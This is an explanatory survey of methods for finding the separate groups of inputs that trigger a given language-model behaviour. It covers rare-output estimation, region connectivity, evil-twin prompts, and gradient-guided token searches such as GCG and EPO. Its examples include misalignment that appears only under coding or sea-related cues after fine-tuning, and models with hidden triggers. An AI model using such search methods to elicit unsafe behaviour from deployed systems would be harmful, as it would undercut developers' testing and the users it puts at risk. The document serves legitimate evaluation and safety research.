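# Searching for distinct input regions that elicit the same AI model behaviour

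## What is being searched, and for what?

A language model reads text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers often want to know which inputs lead a model to a given behaviour, such as producing a particular word, refusing a request, answering in capital letters or giving bad advice. These inputs may fall into several groups that lie far apart and share no obvious feature. Searching for distinct input regions means looking for all of those groups instead of stopping at the first example. Most of the methods come from outside AI. Statisticians developed some for probability distributions with several peaks, and safety engineers developed others to find the conditions under which a simulated car or aircraft fails.

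*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. It tests methods that rewrite part of a text to change a model's next word. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, economists examine it, and the model finishes the sentence about their verdict. The task is to edit one earlier sentence so that "rash" becomes more likely than "sound". The search method produced near-nonsense about shingles, fever and headache, which raised the score of "rash" through its medical meaning, whereas a reader would expect an edit that makes the politician look hasty. Anyone who saw only one of these two kinds of edit would have a poor idea of what leads the model to "rash".

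### Score, threshold and reference distribution

Write x for an input and s(x) for its behaviour score, a number that measures how strongly x produces the behaviour under study. Choose a threshold τ above which the behaviour counts as present. The search is then for the set

S = {x : s(x) > τ}.

A region is a connected piece of S: small steps lead from any point in it to any other without the score falling to the threshold on the way. (What counts as a small step between two texts is a question of its own.)

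Choosing a score takes some thought, because many behaviours are first defined as a yes or no. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from a model M, a distribution over inputs and a yes/no property C of the output, and ask how probable it is that C(M(x)) = 1. If nearly every input gives "no", the property alone doesn't show which inputs are closer to a "yes", so it can't guide a search. In their test case, the behaviour is that the model outputs one chosen token (a word or a fragment of one). The model outputs whichever token has the highest logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, so the chosen token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens works as a behaviour score, with a threshold of zero.

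For looser behaviours, such as giving a certain kind of advice, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer sampled from the model shows the behaviour. The paper also considers the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold. This probability usually has to be estimated from repeated answers, so the estimate is noisy. If 50 answers to a prompt all lack the behaviour, the true rate could still be about 6%, so an input near the threshold may land on either side of it.

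The search also requires a reference distribution p(x), which defines what "rare" means. The probability of the behaviour is the chance that an input drawn from p falls in S, and the probability of a region is the chance that the input falls in that region. Wu and Hilton try eight reference distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, independently drawn English words and fragments of Python code. A region can have negligible probability under one distribution and high probability under another. Wu and Hilton worry about rare outputs because users, especially attackers, may not draw their inputs from the distribution that the developer tested.

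Plain random sampling from p works well for common behaviours but badly for rare ones. With n draws, a behaviour much rarer than one in n almost always gives an estimate of zero, which can't be used to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton's targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They established the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each small model for each distribution, while the methods under test were limited to 65,536 model calls.

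### The spaces

The most direct space to search is the set of token sequences. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Rounding up to 50,000, the number of possible 20-token inputs is

50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³.

There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token inputs with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A machine testing a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. Even changing a single token in one input gives 20 × 49,999, or just under a million, neighbours. Conversations add further turns, so *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) defines the object of the search as a whole sequence of messages that together satisfy a written test rubric.

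Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) narrows the space by training a second model to write the prompts and penalising text to which a language model assigns low probability. This makes the search far more practical, but by design it excludes regions of gibberish. Whether that is a loss depends on the purpose of the search.

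Token space is discrete, so no input lies halfway between two words. The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, but it may point to a place where no token lies. Graham and colleagues say this discreteness is why methods that work on images, where a search can adjust each pixel slightly, are hard to adapt to text.

The other search spaces are continuous. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a search can adjust those numbers directly to produce a soft prompt. A search can also work on activations, the vectors that the model computes at a given layer, or look for a steering vector to add to the activations to change the behaviour. Finally, it can change the model's weights, as fine-tuning does. The sizes below assume a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, the width of Wu and Hilton's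 models.

| Space | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Token sequences | discrete | about 10⁹⁴ points |
| Token embeddings | continuous | 20 × 512 = 10,240 dimensions |
| Activations, one layer and position | continuous | 512 dimensions |
| Steering vectors, one layer | continuous | 512 dimensions |
| Weights | continuous in principle | over 25 million dimensions for the embedding table alone; billions in large models |

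Continuous spaces are easier to search than sequences of tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) restate Wu and Hilton's problem as finding which activation vectors, just before the model's output step, would give the chosen token the highest logit. They made this change because, for the rarest targets, searches over tokens often found no triggering input and so returned an estimate of zero. However, there is no ready-made reference distribution over activations, so Parulekar and Liu fit one to activations recorded from sample inputs, and the accuracy of their probabilities depends on that fit. A vector in the target set may also correspond to no text that anyone could type.

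*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats a model's processing of a prompt as updating a probability distribution over simpler predictive models. It searches for a distribution under which the unwanted behaviour is likely, then recovers a prompt from that distribution.

### Why one example is not enough

Once a search has found one input that produces the behaviour, people usually want to explain the behaviour and repair it. An explanation or repair based on that input can fail in other input regions.

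*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic case on explanations. It examined the ten sentences that most activated each of several single neurons in BERT, an early language model. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia text, its top sentences described historical events with dates. In a collection of novels, they mostly described characters taking things out of pockets and cases. Across four text collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The human tendency to see patterns anywhere explains some of this but not most of it, since both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists and in only 14% of random lists.

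In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 high-activation excerpts for a neuron, sort them into clusters and describe each cluster separately. Earlier work had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but they found that it responds to several unrelated ones, including quantities and personal experiences. The method always makes five clusters, so the number of descriptions doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. The evidence for several meanings is how little the descriptions resemble each other.

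Repairs fail in the same way. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics too. One proposed fix is to mix in harmless training data. Models trained on recipes, some of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to a set of generic questions. But GPT-4o, trained with 20% poisonous recipes, gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time when the questions were reworded to mention fishing or the sea. With 100 answers per question, a true rate of 3% could show up as zero, so I would not rely on the smallest differences in this experiment.

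The gap is much wider in their second one, which mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions with up to 90% code in the mix. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless examples also passed the standard test but failed on prompts with coding cues.

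Wu and Hilton make a related point about adversarial training, which involves searching for bad inputs and training the model on them. They say that protection against the inputs found by one search method generally carries over weakly to the inputs found by another.

How far apart two inputs are depends on how one measures distance, since prompts with very different wording can produce similar activations inside the model. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on answers written entirely in capitals, under an instruction to capitalise. This technique is meant to make the habit disappear when the instruction is removed. The researchers then tested a range of other prompts. Similarity of activations to those from training was a very good predictor of which prompts brought the capitals back (rank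 correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 in two model sizes), while similarity of wording to the original instruction was a poor one (−0.24 and −0.19). The comparison probably overstates the advantage of activations somewhat, because the hand-picked prompts include instructions *not* to capitalise, which resemble the original in wording but ask for the opposite. The result is also only a correlation.

### Three goals

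Finding one input above the threshold, finding every region, and measuring the probability of each region are separate goals. They require different methods, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) make a similar but not identical distinction for cars, aircraft and robots. Their three tasks are finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. For the first task, they define a function c(x) that falls as the system gets closer to failing, count a value below a threshold as a failure, and look for x* = arg min c(x). The negative of c(x) is a behaviour score. None of the three tasks is to list all the separate kinds of failure, although the survey discusses how to reward a search for exploring more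 widely.

Later work in the same field treats that as a gap. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) observes that methods for finding failures tend to converge on a single one, often the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) targets the whole distribution over failures, because a system that acts over time can fail in several separate ways.

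Work on language models often reports results only for the first goal. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* judges a method by its success rate and the number of queries it needs. Both measures are sensible, but a method could score perfectly on them even if all its successes came from the same region.

### A toy landscape

An invented example shows how the goals differ. Let the inputs be the points of a unit square, and let the reference distribution be uniform, so a region's probability is its area. The behaviour score is the height of the ground at each point. Two hills, A and B, rise above the threshold, and the ground between them lies below it. The part of hill A above the threshold has area 0.01, and the part of hill B above it has area 0.001.

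Random sampling hits A once in 100 draws on average and B once in 1,000. After 1,000 draws, a searcher has almost certainly seen A but has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never having seen B. Missing B doesn't matter for the first goal, but it means failing the second. Leaving out B only changes the estimate of the behaviour's total probability from 0.011 to 0.010, so a good estimate is no evidence that the search has found every region. B is still large enough to matter, since 10,000 independent uses of the system would land in it about ten times.

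Hill climbing, which repeatedly takes small steps uphill, is more likely to find B than a single random draw is. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the climb ends at that peak. B's basin covers 5% of the square, and A's covers the other 95%. B's basin is much larger than the part of its hill above the threshold because it includes the lower slopes. One random start in 20 therefore ends on B, compared with one random draw in 1,000, though each climb takes many evaluations of the score.

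An optimiser such as a hill climber returns a point where the score is high, without indicating how much probability surrounds it. Repeating the climb does not measure that probability, since the climbs end on A and B in a ratio of 19 to 1 while the areas are in a ratio of 10 to 1. A sampler returns points in proportion to their probability under a target distribution. If the target is the reference distribution restricted to S, a sampler that works properly returns about ten points from A for each one from B. Many samplers use a softer target. Wu and Hilton, for example, use q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T), where a small T concentrates the points near the highest peaks and a large T makes q close to p. Weighting each point by p(x)/q(x) corrects for the difference between q and p. A sampler's points match its target proportions only in the long run, and a sampler that moves by small steps can take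 extremely long to cross a region of low probability between two peaks, as Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025) explain in *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*.

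## When do two inputs belong to different regions?

Two inputs above the threshold belong to different regions if every route of small steps between them drops to the threshold somewhere. Mathematicians call each region a connected component of the set S. A component is maximal, meaning that no larger connected piece of S contains it (*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, 2018). A region therefore includes every input that can be reached from one example while staying above the threshold, however far away.

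In a continuous space, one number settles the matter for any two inputs x and y. Take every possible path between them, note the lowest score on each path, and keep the highest of these lows:

m(x, y) = max over paths from x to y of (lowest score on the path).

Two inputs x and y belong to the same region exactly when m(x, y) > τ. On a map of mountains, m would be the height of the best pass between two summits.

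### Space, step and threshold

In the toy landscape of two hills, suppose hill A rises to 10, hill B rises to 8, and the best pass between them has a height of 5. With the threshold at 7, there are two regions. At 9, there is only one, because only the top of A is above the threshold. At 4, there is again only one, because a walker can cross the pass between A and B while staying above the threshold. Readers therefore learn very little from a count of regions without the threshold. The heights of the two summits and the pass are more useful, because readers can then choose their own threshold.

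The permitted step size matters just as much. If a gap of 0.2 separates the two regions at a threshold of 7, a step of 0.3 can cross it, and the two count as one region. With no limit on step size, S would always be a single region. Optimisation research includes this choice in the definition of a landscape. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), which deals with software settings, defines a landscape by a search space, a score and a rule that lists each point's neighbours. Often the neighbours are all points within some small distance.

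The last choice is the space itself, and for language models it is often the hardest.

### One-token edits and edits that preserve meaning

In an invented example, a model always gets simple arithmetic right, the behaviour is answering "12", and the only permitted inputs have the form "What is a × b?", where a and b are whole numbers of one token each. Six prompts produce the behaviour: 1 × 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3, 6 × 2 and 12 × 1. Changing only one number in any of these prompts changes the product, so under one-token edits there are six regions containing one prompt each. The shortest routes from 3 × 4 to 4 × 3, for example, go through 4 × 4 or 3 × 3, where the model answers 16 or 9.

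Now let a step be any rewriting that preserves the question's meaning. Swapping the two numbers is then a single step, so the six regions merge into three.

One-token edits can also connect prompts with different meanings. If the searcher can use a division sign too, one edit turns "12 × 1" into "12 / 1". The answer is still 12, so the two prompts belong to the same region under one-token edits. A rule that preserves meaning puts them in different regions because they ask for different operations.

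Allowing longer inputs creates more routes between prompts. A searcher could start from "What is 3 × 4?", add an instruction to reply "12" whatever the numbers are, change both numbers, and then delete the instruction. If the model follows the instruction throughout, this method connects all six of the original prompts.

A human or another model has to judge whether each edit preserves meaning, and may accept each of fifty small rewordings even though the last prompt means something quite different from the first. Such a chain would join regions that the rule was supposed to separate, so it's worth also comparing the first and last prompts directly.

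The space of token embeddings contains still more paths. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tests points between the embeddings of two words. Llama 3 treated any mixture of "apples" and "bananas" as a grammatical part of a sentence, and its output could change smoothly from "yes" to "no". Two prompts may therefore be connected through points that don't correspond to any text.

Smooth output does not guarantee a high score along the whole path. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) followed two continuous paths through the embedding space of a Qwen3 model on a task of addition modulo 17. The output was much steadier near the familiar instruction at the anchor of each path than in the stretch where the model switched to a different interpretation of the task. A barrier could well lie in such a stretch.

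### Regions that only look separate

Showing that two inputs belong to different regions requires ruling out every path between them, which is much harder than finding the one path that would show they belong to the same region. Ruling out every path is possible in a small space such as the six sums, or when a single prompt is isolated. A 20-token prompt has just under a million one-token neighbours, and if all of them score below the threshold, the prompt is a region by itself. For larger regions, failing to find a path usually doesn't show that none exists.

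Early evidence came from image classifiers. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) asked whether a classifier's decision region, the set of images that receive a given label, is one connected piece or many separate pieces. They took two images with the same label and looked at the midpoint between them. If the classifier gave the midpoint a different label, they made the smallest change to it that restored the shared label. They then checked closely spaced points along the straight segments connecting the midpoint to each image. If any point had the wrong label, they repeated the procedure on each segment.

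They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the second, a photograph was paired with an adversarial example, which is an image of something else altered slightly so that the classifier gives it the photograph's label. In the third, the second image was random noise altered in the same way. The results suggested that a connecting path exists in all three settings. The paths had about ten intermediate points on average and were only about one part in 10,000 longer than a straight line. For a path with a single bend in the middle, this would mean a sideways detour of about 0.7% of the distance between the images. These small detours matter because a random mixture of two images kept the label only about 80% of the time.

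*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), a preprint by the same researchers, states that a continuous path "always exists". The published version replaces this with "evidence hints", and a footnote explains that the region's boundary could still cross the path between two sampled points. The softer wording is right, because even a thousand successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, and a sample of images can't reveal a piece of the region that contains none of them.

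*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter threshold, requiring the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the label, to stay high along the whole path. The method starts from a photograph of a goose and moves towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the confidence most, makes a small correction to push the confidence back up, and stops if the confidence falls too far. The final image looks like the terrier to a person, but the classifier still labels it "goose" with high confidence.

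The method worked on arbitrary pairs of images. For a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the average confidence was 0.99 on the starting images and 0.96 along the straight lines from them to the final images. Balasubramanian and colleagues partly attribute this success to the number of dimensions. To a first approximation, the confidence changes only along one direction, the gradient. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 dimensions, which leaves 150,527 directions that hardly affect the confidence. Valleys may therefore be easier to avoid in a real model than in the toy landscape, which has only two dimensions.

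They also tested ordinary adversarial examples. Along the straight line between an adversarial example and a real image of the class it imitates, confidence was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between. Yet Fawzi and colleagues had found paths between pairs of this type by allowing the path to bend and requiring only that the label stay the same. The two studies used different networks for their main results, but the contrast shows why a dip on a straight line is weak evidence that two inputs belong to different regions.

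Work on model weights makes the same distinction. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint between two independently trained models often performs very badly, but that a curved path between them may avoid this barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) greatly lowered the barrier between transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by training a single bend point in the path between them.

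A path can also seem to stay within one region when it doesn't, if the checks along it are too far apart. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) extended the earlier work from paths to surfaces. They drew closed loops through images with the same label and tried to fill each loop with a surface on which every checked point kept that label. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops across six classifiers. Their method accepts a patch of surface once its corners have the right label and are close enough together, with a default limit equivalent to changing every pixel by half a grey level. In an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole's radius was at least as large as that limit. It could miss narrower holes and thin barriers between regions.

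*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) shows a small classifier in which one label's region has two disconnected pieces, so truly separate regions do exist. Every decision region of a simple feed-forward network is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it and the weights and activation function meet certain requirements. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) similarly reports that disconnected regions require at least one layer wider than the input. In weight space, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* finds that the set of perfect solutions for a sufficiently narrow network can split into separate pieces, with different training algorithms ending in different ones.

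Results on image classifiers may be a poor guide to rare behaviours in language models. A classifier with 1,000 labels divides all of image space among them, so each region can be very large. The rare outputs that Wu and Hilton studied occur on as few as one input in a billion. Text also can't be changed in tiny steps, as images can.

The closest test in language models varies the model's internal activations rather than its inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained steering vectors for every layer, which they call shifts, to produce behaviours such as answering in French. They trained each shift from several random seeds, then measured the behaviour at five points on the straight line between two shifts for the same behaviour. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the weakest point kept a median of 99% of the gain at the ends.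 The behaviour was lost along lines towards a random direction. When the two shifts came from different kinds of training data, the behaviour still persisted along the line between them for all 33 pairs of model and language.

In one model, the shifts from different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees. Judged by direction alone, they would look like separate discoveries. However, five points could miss a narrow dip, and the test would also miss any separate region that training did not reach from its starting points.

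Gröger and colleagues also measured the region around each shift, and its size depended heavily on how much of the gain the shift had to keep. They could rotate a shift towards a random direction by up to 34 degrees if it had to keep 90% of its gain, and by up to 50 degrees if it had to keep only half.

### Prompts with evil twins

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example of very different texts with similar effects. The researchers took ordinary requests, such as "Describe the star formation process", and searched for other prompts that would lead the model to give the same answers. The results were mostly garbled mixtures of word fragments and several alphabets. The paper calls them evil twins because they work like the original prompts but are unintelligible.

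For each original prompt p\*, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the model, which for the main experiment was Vicuna-7B. They then looked for the prompt p that made those answers most probable. The search repeatedly replaced single tokens, using gradients to choose promising replacements. This is equivalent to minimising an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

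d(p\*, p) = average of [log P(answer | p\*) − log P(answer | p)],

where the average runs over answers sampled under p\*. It is zero only if the two prompts give every answer the same probability.

For the request about stars, the garbled twin had a divergence of 4.4, which means that a typical answer is about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the original. Over a 100-token answer, that is a difference of only about 4% per token. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3, which means that a typical answer is about 12 million times less probable under the guess than under the original.

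Across 100 requests, the optimised prompt matched the original better than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when the search started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the optimised prompts, because the search minimised the same measure used to compare them with the guesses. It still shows that a readable prompt on the right subject can match the original's behaviour less closely than an unreadable one.

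To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to a range of models and asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original request. The share with the top rating was:

| Model | Top rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% |

Vicuna's own score was only 71%, so most of the other models lost less than it appears from their raw scores. But this test is much looser than the KL divergence, since a response can answer the request without resembling the original model's answers. Many twins also keep a few words that hint at the request. The one about stars still contains "of stars", and another keeps most of a phrase about a data model for drivers. A capable model may guess what the user wanted, which would explain how Gemini Pro could beat Vicuna, the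 model used for the search.

The other tokens also affect the output, however. Replacing a single token with an "unknown" marker generally changed the output more for the twins than for the original prompts. This suggests that a twin has fewer one-token neighbours that preserve the behaviour, and so lies in a narrower part of its region.

The study doesn't establish whether a twin and its original belong to the same region. But each search that started from GPT-4's guess produced a sequence of one-token replacements leading from that readable prompt to a garbled twin. If the divergence never rose above its starting value along that sequence, the guess and the twin belong to the same region at any threshold loose enough to include the guess. A stricter threshold excludes the guess, and the twin may then be isolated.

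### Four criteria for distinctness

There are at least four ways to decide whether two inputs are distinct: how far apart they are, whether a path connects them, whether they differ in meaning, and whether the model processes them differently. These criteria often give different answers for the same pair of inputs.

| Pair | Distance | Connecting path | Meaning to a person | Processing in the model |
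|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 3 × 4?" and "What is 4 × 3?" | two tokens | none by one-token edits within the template | same | unknown |
| Goose photograph and terrier look-alike labelled "goose" | very large | straight line | different | unknown |
| Readable prompt and its evil twin | most tokens differ | unknown | clear in one, garbled in the other | different in the middle layers, similar near the end |

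The last entry in the table comes from a 2025 follow-up, summarised in *Intriguing properties of language models*, a web page from the evil twins group at George Washington University. A simple classifier that used only a few of the model's activations could tell optimised prompts from their natural twins with high accuracy. In instruction-tuned models, the two prompts produced similar predictions in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again towards the end. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites an earlier finding that machine-generated prompts often follow different activation pathways from natural ones. A prompt and its twin are therefore nearly the same input when judged by output, but at least partly distinct when judged by internal processing.

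The GWU group switched off the activations that best separated optimised prompts from natural ones, and found that this didn't consistently affect the optimised prompts more. So a difference in activations doesn't prove that two inputs rely on different mechanisms. Proving that would take an intervention that removes the behaviour for one input but not the other.

The right criterion depends on the purpose of the search. A connecting path is the right test for predicting whether a step-by-step search can get from one example to another, as long as the path uses the steps that the search takes. If the search changes one token at a time, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 are separate targets, even though a reader would count them as one finding.

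Separating inputs by meaning is more useful to a developer who wants to know which ordinary requests lead to a behaviour. It also matters for defences. Melamed and colleagues suggest filtering out improbable text as one protection against malicious twins, but that filter would not stop a fluent prompt with the same effect.

Distance is the criterion that takes the least compute, and it works well for removing near-copies from a list of results. However, it needs an arbitrary cut-off, and it can separate inputs from the same region or group inputs from different ones, as in the examples of the sums and the goose.

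The internal mechanism matters most for explaining or repairing a behaviour, since a repair that disables one mechanism may leave another working. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment with capital letters, similar activations predicted the habit's return far better than similar wording did, which supports looking inside the model for this purpose. Mechanism is also the hardest criterion to apply, because it requires access to the model's activations and an experiment for each suspected mechanism.

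## What does a local optimiser find, and what do restarts add?

A local optimiser, such as the hill climber in the toy landscape, stops when none of the small changes it tries raises the behaviour score, so each run ends near a single peak. Restarting it from other inputs may find other peaks, and the number of restarts needed depends on the sizes of their basins of attraction.

### Gradient ascent

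On a continuous input such as a soft prompt, the usual local optimiser is gradient ascent. Each round computes the gradient of the score at the current input and moves a short way in that direction:

x_new = x + η · ∇s(x),

where ∇s(x) is the gradient and η controls the length of the step. In an invented example, the input is a single number and the score around one peak is s(x) = 8 − (x − 3)². The gradient is then just the slope, 2(3 − x). A climb from x = 1 with η = 0.1 begins like this:

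| Round | x | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 5.44 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 6.36 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 6.95 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 7.33 | 1.64 |

With a threshold of 7, the climb enters the region in round 4. Each round covers a fifth of the remaining distance to x = 3, so the steps shrink as the slope flattens, and the climb converges there. A taller hill around x = 20 would not change the result, because each round uses only the slope at the current point.

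The value of η can change the result. With η = 1, the same climb jumps from 1 to 5 and back forever. In a landscape with several hills, a jump of that length might land on the slope of a different hill. A basin of attraction therefore depends on the optimiser and its settings as well as on the landscape.

Gradient ascent on a soft prompt produces vectors, so a searcher who wants text must convert them back into tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that replacing each vector with the nearest token can produce a prompt that barely activates the target. They search over tokens directly instead.

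### Using the gradient to choose tokens

A single neuron is a harmless target for such a search. Its activation is a number, so it can serve as the behaviour score, and the task is to find text that maximises it. With a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, about 600,000 single-token replacements are possible. That is too many to test in every round, so the gradient helps choose which ones to test.

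Let e_a be the embedding of the current token at some position, e_b the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated effect of the swap is

change in score ≈ g · (e_b − e_a).

One backward pass through the model gives g for all 12 positions, and multiplying by the table of embeddings then gives an estimate for each of the 600,000 swaps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023 that many later ones extend, uses these estimates in a loop. With typical settings, each round goes as follows:

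1. Estimate the effect of every swap.
2. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of the prompt, and in each one replace the token at a random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 32 copies and keep the one with the highest score.

A local optimum is a prompt that no single token swap can improve. GCG may stall before reaching one because its shortlists hold only about 1% of the possible swaps, and each round tests just 32 of those.

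The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its current rate. In the example above, the slope at x = 1 is 4. At x = 1.1, the predicted score is 4.4 and the true score is 4.39. At x = 6, the predicted score is 24 and the true score is −1. Gradient ascent avoids this problem by taking short steps, but a token search can't do the same because it has to replace whole tokens.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how much the estimate helps. Their targets came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros. Each number is called a latent and ideally responds to one concept. For 50 latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B model, they replayed the most and least successful GCG climbs, drew 64 swaps at a time from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, and recorded which swaps raised the latent's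 activation.

Swapping in a token from near the top of the 1,024-token list was hardly more likely to help than swapping in one from near the bottom, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, though, better-ranked ones helped more often. The estimate is therefore useful for discarding most of the vocabulary but poor at ranking what remains.

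The estimate also gave low ranks to some tokens that did help, mostly punctuation and formatting. Every restart uses the same estimate, so if a region is reachable only through tokens that the estimate undervalues, even a hundred restarts may all miss it.

GCG usually produces unreadable text. Its score doesn't reward readability, and few token sequences are readable, so most swaps that raise the score also make the text less readable.

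### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find readable prompts as well. It subtracts a penalty for improbable text from the activation f(t) of a prompt t:

L(t) = f(t) − λ · (average cross-entropy per token of t).

Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. It is lower for ordinary text than for gibberish. Extracts of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

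The best value of λ differs between targets, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt, using a gradient shortlist as GCG does. For each λ, it then keeps the best-scoring of the 256 copies, even if that copy came from a prompt kept for another λ. The resulting prompts range from fluent and weakly activating to garbled and strongly activating.

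One test searched for text that did not contain the word "dog" but would make the model Pythia-12B continue with it. The score was the logit difference from Wu and Hilton's test case, with "dog" as the chosen token. A fairly fluent prompt about what can "quickly startle your" scored 0.97, and a stranger one that began "canine not running is shown by" scored 3.24. The highest score, 4.62, came from a string whose tokens were on average about 200 times less probable than those of the fairly fluent prompt.

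The separate peaks are easier to see in a neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained some form of "for example", including "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Below 5, many unrelated prompts activated the neuron.

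A searcher who kept only the best of the 60 runs would conclude that the neuron detects examples, and would miss everything else that activates it moderately. The runs that got stuck at lower activations help show what else does. Thompson and colleagues note that EPO has a mild tendency towards diversity because different starts get stuck in different places.

They also explain one way EPO gets stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing only one of them breaks the word, which makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation. Changing both at once might improve fluency and activation, but EPO changes one token at a time, so it would have to go through a prompt with the broken word first.

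Much of EPO's advantage over searching existing text comes from its ability to produce gibberish. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers and looked for prompts whose activations aligned with them. EPO reached higher alignments than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better.

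### Fluent changes to a context

Graham and colleagues tested EPO more widely with ContextBench, which contains 715 tasks: 205 latents to activate, 500 stories whose next word should change, and 10 models with hidden triggers. They also built two variants that make larger changes. EPO-Assist asks GPT-4o to write new versions of the current prompts every 50 rounds. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the most strongly activating quarter of the tokens and some others at random, then has a second language model fill in the rest.

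The comparison on latents included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The activation results below cover 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B. An activation of 1 matches the activation on the strongest example in a large text collection.

| Method | Mean activation | Share of latents on which it beats EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
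| GCG | 2.11 | 6% |
| Strongest dataset examples | 0.85 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, given a description and examples | 0.45 | 3% |

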